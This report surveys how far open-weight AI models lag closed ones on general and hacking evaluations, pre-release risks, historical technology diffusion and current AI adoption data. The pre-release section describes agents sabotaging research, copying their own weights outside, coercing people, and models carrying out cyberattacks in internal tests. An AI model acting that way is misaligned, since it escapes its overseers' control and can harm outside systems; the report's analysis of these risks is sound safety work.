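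AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. They ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that take a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and a fixed limit on how much text it could process. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

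The second kind was the *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into step by step. One range had 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been the best model of its time. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it had only a few, and because a model might stall either because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The ranges also had no defenders, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what would happen to a well-guarded company.

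Epoch AI measures the overall lag between open and closed models with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The open model had to score higher in at least 5 percent of recalculations with resampled benchmark results. By this generous rule, the average lag was four months. It was six months when Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher.

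In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a hacking version of the same index. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and below Mythos Preview (165). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

Other groups have reached similar figures by different methods. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on its own evaluations. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research measured offensive capability by the length of task a model can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) identified the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score on a general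 index. The most recent result, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), used three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones.

| Measurement | Ability | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best on each day | Varies | 4 months (6 by the strict rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
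| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder, 2026 | Length of hacking task | Open models together | Varies | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
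| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release |
| AISI, December 2026 | Simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 5 months |

The lag varies by ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 two months closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, possibly because Chinese developers have been tuning their open models for hacking, as Axios reported. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, though it trailed both at writing exploits. The tuning may also be why AISI saw the hacking gap narrow while Epoch saw the general gap grow slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months.

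Raschka's lag figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro also grew, from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December, because no better open model had appeared. The lag measured at release is the shortest wait for an open equivalent, and it grows each day until a better open model comes out.

### Why the true lag is longer

All these measurements start the clock when a closed model becomes known to outsiders. If the developer's staff had the ability earlier, the interval from first use to open release is longer by exactly that head start:

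true lag = measured lag + time between first internal use and release.

For Mythos Preview, the last term is 42 days if the lag is measured from the partner release. If the measurement counts only models that anyone could use, as Raschka's does, it starts from Fable 5's release and the term is 105 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 148 days after Mythos 5. If Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5 for six weeks before its release, as they did with Mythos Preview, the true lag would be about 190 days, more than six months instead of five. That figure still leaves out any ability the model already had as a training checkpoint. Model 2 can't be included because it has no release date.

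Epoch gives two reasons why it may underestimate how far behind open models are. First, leading companies hold back some of their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Epoch's index includes only models with enough public results. Second, open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Other errors make the gap look larger than it is. Testers often run open models through outside hosting firms, which may degrade them, and AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

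A government worried about one company's lead over everyone else needs to know the true lag, including the time when the model was secret. Software maintainers can't use that time to prepare, because their warning starts when the developer tells them what the model can do. For Glasswing's partners, that was in April.

### Danger before release

Most early company policies promised to test a model before the public could use it. In January 2025, METR argued against relying on this in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, because a powerful model can also harm outsiders while it is still inside the company. Manufacturers crash-test cars before selling them because the main danger is to the customer, and a car that never leaves the factory hurts nobody. The same logic works for AI if the danger comes from customers who misuse a model or from mass adoption. METR identified three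 ways a model could harm outsiders before its release.

Criminals or foreign governments could steal the weights or the research secrets needed to build a similar model. Employees could use the model for their own ends, and METR thinks society probably does not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems. AI agents could pursue goals nobody gave them, and might sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping them. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. METR also ranked the steps by how reversible they are. A company can end the risks of public access or internal use by ending that access or use, but it risks theft of a trained model for as long as it keeps the weights.

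METR wanted companies to forecast what a model could do before training it, and to test it for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wanted them to secure the weights of one model before building a more powerful one, to monitor how staff and agents use it, and to tell the public about risks from unreleased models. Governments already require people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology to maintain strong security long before anyone deploys the results.

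In 2025 much of this was hypothetical, but by mid-2026 there was some evidence for the danger from agents. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic disclosed in June that three of its models, including one it had not released, had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" because of such incidents. These cases are weaker evidence about theft or misuse by employees, which a company might not detect or publicise.

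Anthropic partly met METR's request by reviewing Mythos Preview before widespread internal use. But the review lasted one day and dealt with the model's behaviour, and the system card describes problems in Anthropic's safety processes that the company found only after staff had used the model.

There is still a good case for testing models before release. METR makes part of that case and never proposed dropping the tests. They can prevent harm by outsiders, such as cybercrime or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. A company may trust its engineers with a model that it could not safely release to the public.

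Early tests also cover a different version of the model from the one released. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model throughout training, and most results in its system card come from the final snapshot because earlier ones can behave differently. Safeguards may not exist until late in the process. For example, nobody could have used an early snapshot to test whether Fable 5 would pass the right questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested the finished product and had outsiders attack it before releasing it to the public.

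Tests before an open-weight release should focus mainly on what the model can do without safeguards, because users can remove them. The developer also can't correct a mistake after release. When Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to security partners in August, it could still act on what they found, but once it published the weights, it could only warn people.

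## How long earlier general-purpose technologies took to spread

To study how long a technology takes to spread after its release, economists usually look at earlier *general-purpose technologies*, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions. They cite electricity most often, largely because of the economic historian Paul David's article "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that an observer in 1900 might have said the same of dynamos, the machines that generate electric current. Large gains from electricity appeared in the statistics about forty years after the first power stations opened, and David thought the gains from computers might be late for similar reasons.

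### Electric motors in American factories

In 1881 Thomas Edison built generating stations at Pearl Street in Manhattan and Holborn in London, and within a year he was selling electricity, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Factories probably first used electric motors in 1883, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). By 1889 electric motors made up a little over 15,000 of the roughly 5.8 million horsepower of machine-driving capacity in American factories, or about a quarter of one percent.

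The table combines the electric share with the economist John Kendrick's estimates of factory productivity, which Devine reproduces. Both productivity columns are indexed to 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
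| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electricity's share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points in the 1910s and 25 points in the 1920s. Output per hour rose 12 percent in the 1910s and 72 percent in the 1920s. By 1919, most factory power was already electric, but there was little sign of it in the productivity figures. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found the same acceleration in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few exceptional firms can't explain it.

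### Why the gains waited

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling on every floor, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working. The machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

Most early adopters replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old pulleys. In the 1890s some factories adopted *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, so even a plant that saved a quarter of its fuel cut its total costs by less than 1 percent.

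The large gains came with *unit drive*, which gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where the shafts had been, and add a new wing without stopping the rest of the factory. Single-storey buildings with lighter walls and roofs became practical. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The reports came from enthusiasts, and the average factory probably gained less. But engineers knew about the benefit almost twenty years before it showed up in national figures.

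David and Wright attribute most of the slow adoption before the 1920s to old factories that still worked. Owners had no reason to scrap a serviceable steam plant, and adding a few motors to one brought few of the benefits. Machine makers were also slow to adapt, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their range for unit drive. Cheap grid power came late too. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves, and by 1919 they were buying it for 57 percent. Engineers also took decades to agree on the best design. Devine cites a General Electric engineer who still recommended group drive for many purposes in 1926.

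Even with all of this in place, the surge might not have come in the 1920s without events unrelated to motors, so nobody could have predicted its timing from the date of the first motor. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial workers' inflation-adjusted hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years before. David and Wright argue that higher wages pushed employers to reorganise work while an investment boom let them build new plants.

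### Steam and the computer

Steam took even longer to spread. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added very little to British productivity growth before 1830. He estimated that its largest effect, about 0.4 percentage points a year, came between 1850 and 1870.

Reorganisation can't explain this delay, because factories that switched from water to steam kept the same shafts and belts. Devine found that American manufacturers adopted steam mainly for its cost and because they could use it anywhere and in any season. Crafts attributes the delay to the engine itself, which reached its potential only when high-pressure designs spread after 1850. A capability milestone for "a steam engine that can drive a mill" would fall in the eighteenth century, but much later if it also required a low price per unit of power.

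Computers fit David's account better. Firms could buy them from the early 1950s, but American output per hour grew by only about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995. It then grew by close to 3 percent a year for about a decade before slowing again, and economists credit information technology with much of the speed-up. The first mass-market personal computer reached early adopters in 1981, and most American households had a personal computer about twenty years later, according to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025).

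### The S-curve

The share of people or firms that use a new technology often follows an S-shaped path, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few non-users remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here s(t) is the share that has adopted by year t, t₀ is the year the share reaches half, and r sets the speed of adoption. The share is 10 percent when exp(−r(t − t₀)) equals 9, which is ln 9 / r years before t₀. It is 90 percent when exp(−r(t − t₀)) equals 1/9, which is ln 9 / r years after t₀. Going from 10 to 90 percent therefore takes 2 ln 9 / r years, or about 4.39/r. That is about 29 years if r is 0.15 and 7 years if r is 0.6.

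Factory electrification fits the curve fairly well. With r = 0.14 and a midpoint in 1918, the formula gives 22 percent for 1909 and 82 percent for 1929, against actual figures of 25 and 78 percent. The climb from 10 to 90 percent would take about 31 years, from 1902 to 1934. That leaves out the slow start, the 19 years between the first factory motor and 1902.

Economists have two main explanations for the shape. In "epidemic" models, people learn about a technology from those who already use it, so adoption is fastest when there are many users and many non-users. In other models, firms differ in how much they would gain. As the technology gets cheaper and better, it becomes worthwhile first for a few unusual firms, then for most firms, and finally for the rest. Electric motors followed the second pattern at least in part. Printers and makers of clothing and textiles adopted them first because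 they especially needed cleanliness and steady speed.

The curve describes past adoption much better than it predicts future adoption. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, gives a more general version whose ceiling can be below 100 percent. If 5 percent of firms use a technology, it could be a twentieth of the way to universal adoption or a quarter of the way to a ceiling of 20 percent. The early data look almost the same in both cases.

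### How long technologies took to reach other countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) provides the broadest evidence, extending beyond electrification in one country. It studied 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average.

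Few countries recorded when they first used each technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the dates from yearly figures for the amount in use, such as tonnes of steam and motor ships. In their model, better versions of a technology keep appearing, and each one increases use by less when a country already has many, so use rises steeply at first and then flattens. After allowing for a country's income, they could estimate how long ago it had started using a technology from how quickly growth was slowing. The estimate didn't depend on the amount in use, so a country could have started early and still own few ships.

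The 2008 draft by Comin and Hobijn gives starting dates for merchant ships of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so even the United States, the earliest of the four, started 25 years later. The draft's overall average lag is 47 years, slightly longer than in the published version, and the median is 35. The standard deviation is 39 years, so the lag in a single case can be far from the average.

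On average, the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later the technology was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The trend was almost as steep before 1950 as after it, so it started long before digital technology. It can't continue forever, as Comin and Hobijn acknowledge. Personal computers, which date from 1973, had an average lag of 14 years. At the same rate of decline, the lag would have reached zero for technologies invented around 2006.

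Later studies of more technologies found similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) reports an average of 42 years for 25 technologies, and Fink and colleagues report 41 years for 31. The table's last column follows from Fink and colleagues' estimates of how heavily developing countries, compared with advanced economies, use each technology once they have it.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag before arrival | Use in developing countries, relative to advanced ones |
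|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years | 74% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

Some of this speed-up depends on which starting date researchers choose. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, a capability milestone, and get an average lag of 56 years. They date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, a release milestone, and get 2 years. They date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although electric cars were on the road in the 1890s.

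The data also cut off the longest lags for recent inventions. Comin and Hobijn's figures end in 2003, so no country could show a lag of more than twenty years for a technology invented in 1983. This can't fully explain why newer technologies show shorter lags, because lags also fell between the railway and the car, and both have more than a century of data.

### Arrival and heavy use

A country can adopt a technology early and use little of it for decades. The internet reached countries within six years on average, but developing countries then used it less than half as much as advanced ones. According to Fink and colleagues, developing countries have caught up much more in how soon they get new technologies than in how much they use them. Among technologies from before 1990, the gap in use was wider for the newer ones.

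The 4G figure seems to break the pattern because it is based on the number of people who live within range of a 4G network, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. Measuring how much people use 4G would require figures such as data traffic per person.

Researchers can also measure the delay in use directly, by counting how many years earlier the leading country reached the same level. Vietnam in 1994 had as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1980, so it was 14 years behind.

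The logistic curve leaves out this kind of delay because it counts adopters, so a factory with one motor in the basement counts the same as one with a motor on every machine. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies no longer follow a logistic curve once the data include how heavily each adopter uses them. An adoption milestone for AI could therefore be reached years earlier if it counts firms where someone has used the technology than if it measures the share of work done with it.

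### The productivity J-curve

Adopters also have to spend time and money on changes that national statistics mostly miss. Statisticians count a machine that a firm buys as investment, but when the firm takes staff off their usual work to redesign procedures or retrain colleagues, the statistics show the wages and usually no product. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out the consequences for measured productivity in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021).

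Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years it assigns 10 of them to reorganise the work around a new technology. The other 90 make $9 million worth of goods a year, so measured output per worker falls to $90,000. But the 10 are creating a better way of working, at a cost of $1 million a year in forgone goods. If statisticians counted that as output at its cost, output per worker would still be $100,000.

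In the third year all 100 workers go back to making goods, and each makes $115,000 worth. Measured productivity is 15 percent higher than at the start, but some of the increase is a return on the firm's unrecorded $2 million investment. If investments like this normally earn 25 percent a year, including the cost of keeping the new procedures up to date, this one accounts for $500,000 of the year's $11.5 million in output. The other $11 million is $110,000 per worker, a true gain of 10 percent.

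| Period | Measured output per worker | With the hidden investment counted |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Years 1 and 2 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Year 3 onwards | $115,000 | $110,000 |

Measured productivity dips and then rises above where it started, tracing a J on a graph. Across an economy, the dip appears while firms are investing heavily in reorganisation, and the rise appears when they invest less and benefit from the results. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, once they counted the hidden investment that went with computers and software. They inferred the size of that investment from share prices, reasoning that investors pay more for a firm with valuable know-how. An overpriced stock market would therefore inflate the estimate.

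A J-curve would make productivity a misleading measure for tracking AI, because the figures could show no gain or even a loss while firms were reorganising most intensively. But weak productivity is not evidence of a J-curve, because productivity would also dip if firms bought a technology and found it useless, and only a later rise would distinguish the two cases.

### How far the history applies to AI

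The historical record gives little support for predicting economic effects from an invention date. In Fink and colleagues' data, the year of invention accounts for a little under half of the variation in arrival lags (measured on a logarithmic scale), and arrival can come decades before any effect on productivity. Sarma and colleagues put the delay between the first adoption of electricity and sector-wide productivity gains at two to four decades, but warn decision-makers not to assume that such gaps will hold for AI.

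AI has spread faster than the internet did partly because it needs much less new equipment at the user's end. American farms got electricity more than thirty years after cities did because power lines had to be built to reach them. People can use a chatbot on a phone or computer they already own, and Appel and colleagues think this helps to explain why AI took two years to reach adoption rates that the internet took about five to reach. In 1909, most factories with motors still had to make their own power, a kind of obstacle that cloud computing seems to have removed for AI users from the start.

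A law firm that gives every lawyer a chatbot but keeps the same division of work still needs to reorganise, much like a textile mill that used an electric motor to turn its old shafts. Appel and colleagues studied how businesses used Anthropic's models in 2025, and they suggest that some firms will need to do costly work on their data and organisation before they can give a model the information required for complex tasks. Their sample consists of early adopters, so ordinary firms may find this harder.

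More radically, AI could do part of the reorganising. Appel and colleagues credit Anton Korinek with the observation that AI might help firms work out how to use a new technology, as skilled workers used to. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and provided free engineering and installation, because factories didn't gain automatically from unit drive. An AI company could do the same with software agents, at a much lower cost per customer. Agents might also rewrite old software that firms would otherwise keep because replacing it cost too much, much as owners kept their steam plants before 1920. If this raised the growth rate r from electricity's 0.14 to 0.6, the climb from 10 to 90 percent adoption would shrink from 31 years to 7.

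How much AI could speed its own adoption depends on what is holding firms back. AI that does engineering work cheaply and around the clock helps if the obstacle is know-how or the cost of conversion. It helps much less if the obstacle is a licensing rule, a dispute over who is liable for mistakes, or a building that will last another twenty years. The record for AI is still too short to show which obstacle matters most, and history offers few comparisons. Economists have proposed many general-purpose technologies, from the waterwheel to the laser, but David and Wright worry that the lists have grown too long for every entry to be a separate revolution. The short list of undisputed cases also leaves out every technology that looked promising but never spread.

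These delays all concern ordinary firms that want to produce more, but the first states with nuclear weapons gained their power without the technology spreading through the economy.

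## How fast AI is being adopted

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a quarter of American businesses report using AI. Whether that is fast adoption depends on what counts as using AI.

At an accounting firm with fifty staff, anyone could have opened a chatbot on a phone since 2022, so the firm has had *access* for years. *Occasional use* begins when someone asks the chatbot to tidy up an email, and *daily use* when staff use it every day. *Redesigned work* means that the partners have changed who does what, perhaps by letting an AI agent match invoices to payments while clerks check the cases it can't settle. The firm's *measured output* rises only if it then handles more accounts per paid hour. Each layer has its own adoption milestone, and a firm can stay at any layer for years.

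### What the surveys ask

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In the round covering 19 October to 1 November 2026, 25.0 percent of employers reported using AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier, according to Census data reproduced in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied. Large firms were more likely to report using AI, with an average of 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees over the six surveys to early October, compared with 21.1 percent among firms with five to nine, as calculated by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

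Measured adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes. When it began asking about use in any business function, the figure jumped to about 18 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The old measure had grown by 68 percent in the year to September 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). At that pace, a milestone of 15 percent of firms would have seemed about nine months away in October 2025, but the new question pushed the figure past it by mid-November. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence" and explained that this was the new name for AI. The share answering yes barely changed, from 24.6 percent before to 24.2 percent just after.

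If the past year's figures followed the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the growth rate r would be about 0.49, compared with 0.14 for electric power in American factories. Half of businesses would be using AI by early 2029, and the climb from 10 to 90 percent would take about nine years, compared with 31 for factory electrification. But one year of data can't establish the ceiling. The comparison also makes AI adoption look faster, because the factory series measured the share of power that was electric, while the Census Bureau counts any business that used AI even once in two weeks.

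Businesses have predicted their own AI use well over short periods. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9 percent of businesses at the beginning of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, which matched actual use at the end of June. More than 20 percent expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and 21.7 percent were doing so in late June.

Other researchers have measured the deeper layers of adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by their number of employees. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, such as accounting, journalism and software development.

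| Layer | What the figure measures | Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional use | US businesses that used AI in the last two weeks | October 2026 | 25.0% | Kent Applied |
| Occasional use | The same, weighted by employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Occasional use | Americans who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% | Allen |
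| Occasional use | Firms in four countries that actively use AI | Published February 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Time spent | Executives' own use of AI | Published February 2026 | 1.5 hours a week | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Daily use | Danish workers whose employer does nothing to promote chatbots | Late 2024 | About 7% | Humlum and Vestergaard |
| Daily use | Danish workers whose employer encourages use and provides chatbots and training | Late 2024 | 28% | Humlum and Vestergaard |
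| Redesigned work | Danish chatbot users with new tasks that came from using chatbots, where employers promote them | Late 2024 | About 17% | Humlum and Vestergaard |
| Measured output | Executives who saw no effect on jobs or productivity in three years | Published February 2026 | About 90% | Yotzov and colleagues |

Adoption figures are much smaller when they measure hours of use instead of the number of users. An executive who uses AI for 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week spends less than 4 percent of that time with it. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point about an August 2024 survey, in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The survey's researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which amounts to assuming that AI makes each hour of use about 25 percent more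 productive.

The newest figures cover the shallowest layer of adoption. The Danish figures for daily use date from before coding agents were common, so daily use is probably higher now. The Anthropic Economic Index, last updated on 26 June 2026, has more recent data on how people use Anthropic's model, Claude. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled Claude conversations and requests from other companies' software, and labelled what each conversation produced. About 93 percent of conversations produced something useful, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026). The index can't provide an adoption rate because it leaves out people who use only rival products or no AI.

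### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if models improve quickly, because companies still have to build products from the models and people have to learn to use those products. High test scores therefore don't count against their forecast, but evidence of fast and deep adoption would.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety sets the strictest limit on how fast AI is adopted. An earlier paper, "Against Predictive Optimization", listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave in order to make decisions about them, such as estimating who will commit another crime. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers, the design behind modern language models. There are good reasons for such caution. The health software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis that seemed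 accurate in its own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly "predicting" what doctors already knew. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce safety limits.

AI learns slowly from practice when mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because, for safety, they could expand the driving only gradually in each round. In ordinary offices, much of the knowledge an AI system would need is unwritten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI may have to learn it separately in each organisation,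 partly because firms don't want to share sensitive data.

The last limit is reorganisation, which factories needed before they benefited from electric motors. Radiology suggests that even a clear advantage in ability may not be enough. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people to stop training radiologists, saying AI would outperform them within five years. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan shows that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any known task.

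These examples are strong evidence about medicine, criminal justice and driving, but much weaker evidence about work where mistakes do little harm and someone notices them within minutes.

### Why software is different

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts much of this, including that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact. The best evidence for their critics comes from software development. By February 2026, about a year after Anthropic first released its coding agent Claude Code, the agent was writing roughly 4 percent of all changes recorded on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

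AI companies have adopted AI much more deeply. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to make each change. By these estimates, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of that engineer's work on a small but growing share of working days. At Anthropic, staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some METR colleagues disagree. Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic's research as a whole may not have doubled in speed, because it also depends on computing power.

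Critics also argue that capable agents can do much of the integration work that slowed earlier technologies, such as connecting old databases or rewriting software. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. By August, AI agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The gains extended beyond code, as each salesperson closed more sales and staff processed more contracts. But human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff began building tools to monitor the agents instead.

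Anthropic is about as favourable a case for adopting agents as one could find, since it makes them, employs experts in using them and doesn't have to persuade a cautious legal department to buy from an outside supplier. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 businesses that use Claude, who often said that the most valuable uses required reorganising roles and workplaces. Agents can probably shorten the technical part of that process, but managers still have to decide who is responsible for what.

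AI coding tools also spread quickly because computers can test much of the code, developers can usually undo mistakes, and users know how to adapt the tools themselves. Other fields lack these advantages. A hospital that wants AI to prescribe drugs, for example, has none of them. The rapid adoption of coding tools is therefore weak evidence against a forecast that AI will take decades to spread in safety-critical work, but good evidence against applying that forecast to all office work.

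### Missing adoption or missing ability

Slow adoption could mean that AI can already do the work but firms are slow to use it, or that tests overstate what AI can do in practice and firms are right to hold back. In the first case, the effects could arrive suddenly once firms overcome the obstacles, while in the second they will have to wait for better models.

If AI's ability is real, people who already have the tools should be getting a lot more done. METR tested this in a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and even afterwards they thought it had saved them 20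 percent. In this group, test scores and users' impressions both overstated what AI could do.

METR started a second trial with newer AI tools in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and 4 percent less for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals run from a substantial saving to a 9 percent slowdown, so neither result rules out AI having no effect on speed.

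The real gain was probably larger, because developers' reluctance to work without AI undermined the experiment. METR found that more developers were refusing to take part because they might have to do half their work without AI, though it had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also couldn't say how long each task had taken.

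METR then surveyed people in May 2026. Respondents' median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. They also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. The groups and measures differ, but the contrast is a reason to discount the larger figures. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mismatch, gave the lowest estimates.

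### Complete jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects without depending on anyone to adopt them. According to *Epoch AI's* listing, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them, for over $140,000. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its finished work is at least as good as the professional's. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. The test doesn't require clients to trust the agent or firms to reorganise, so a failure reflects the agent's ability or the testers' setup.

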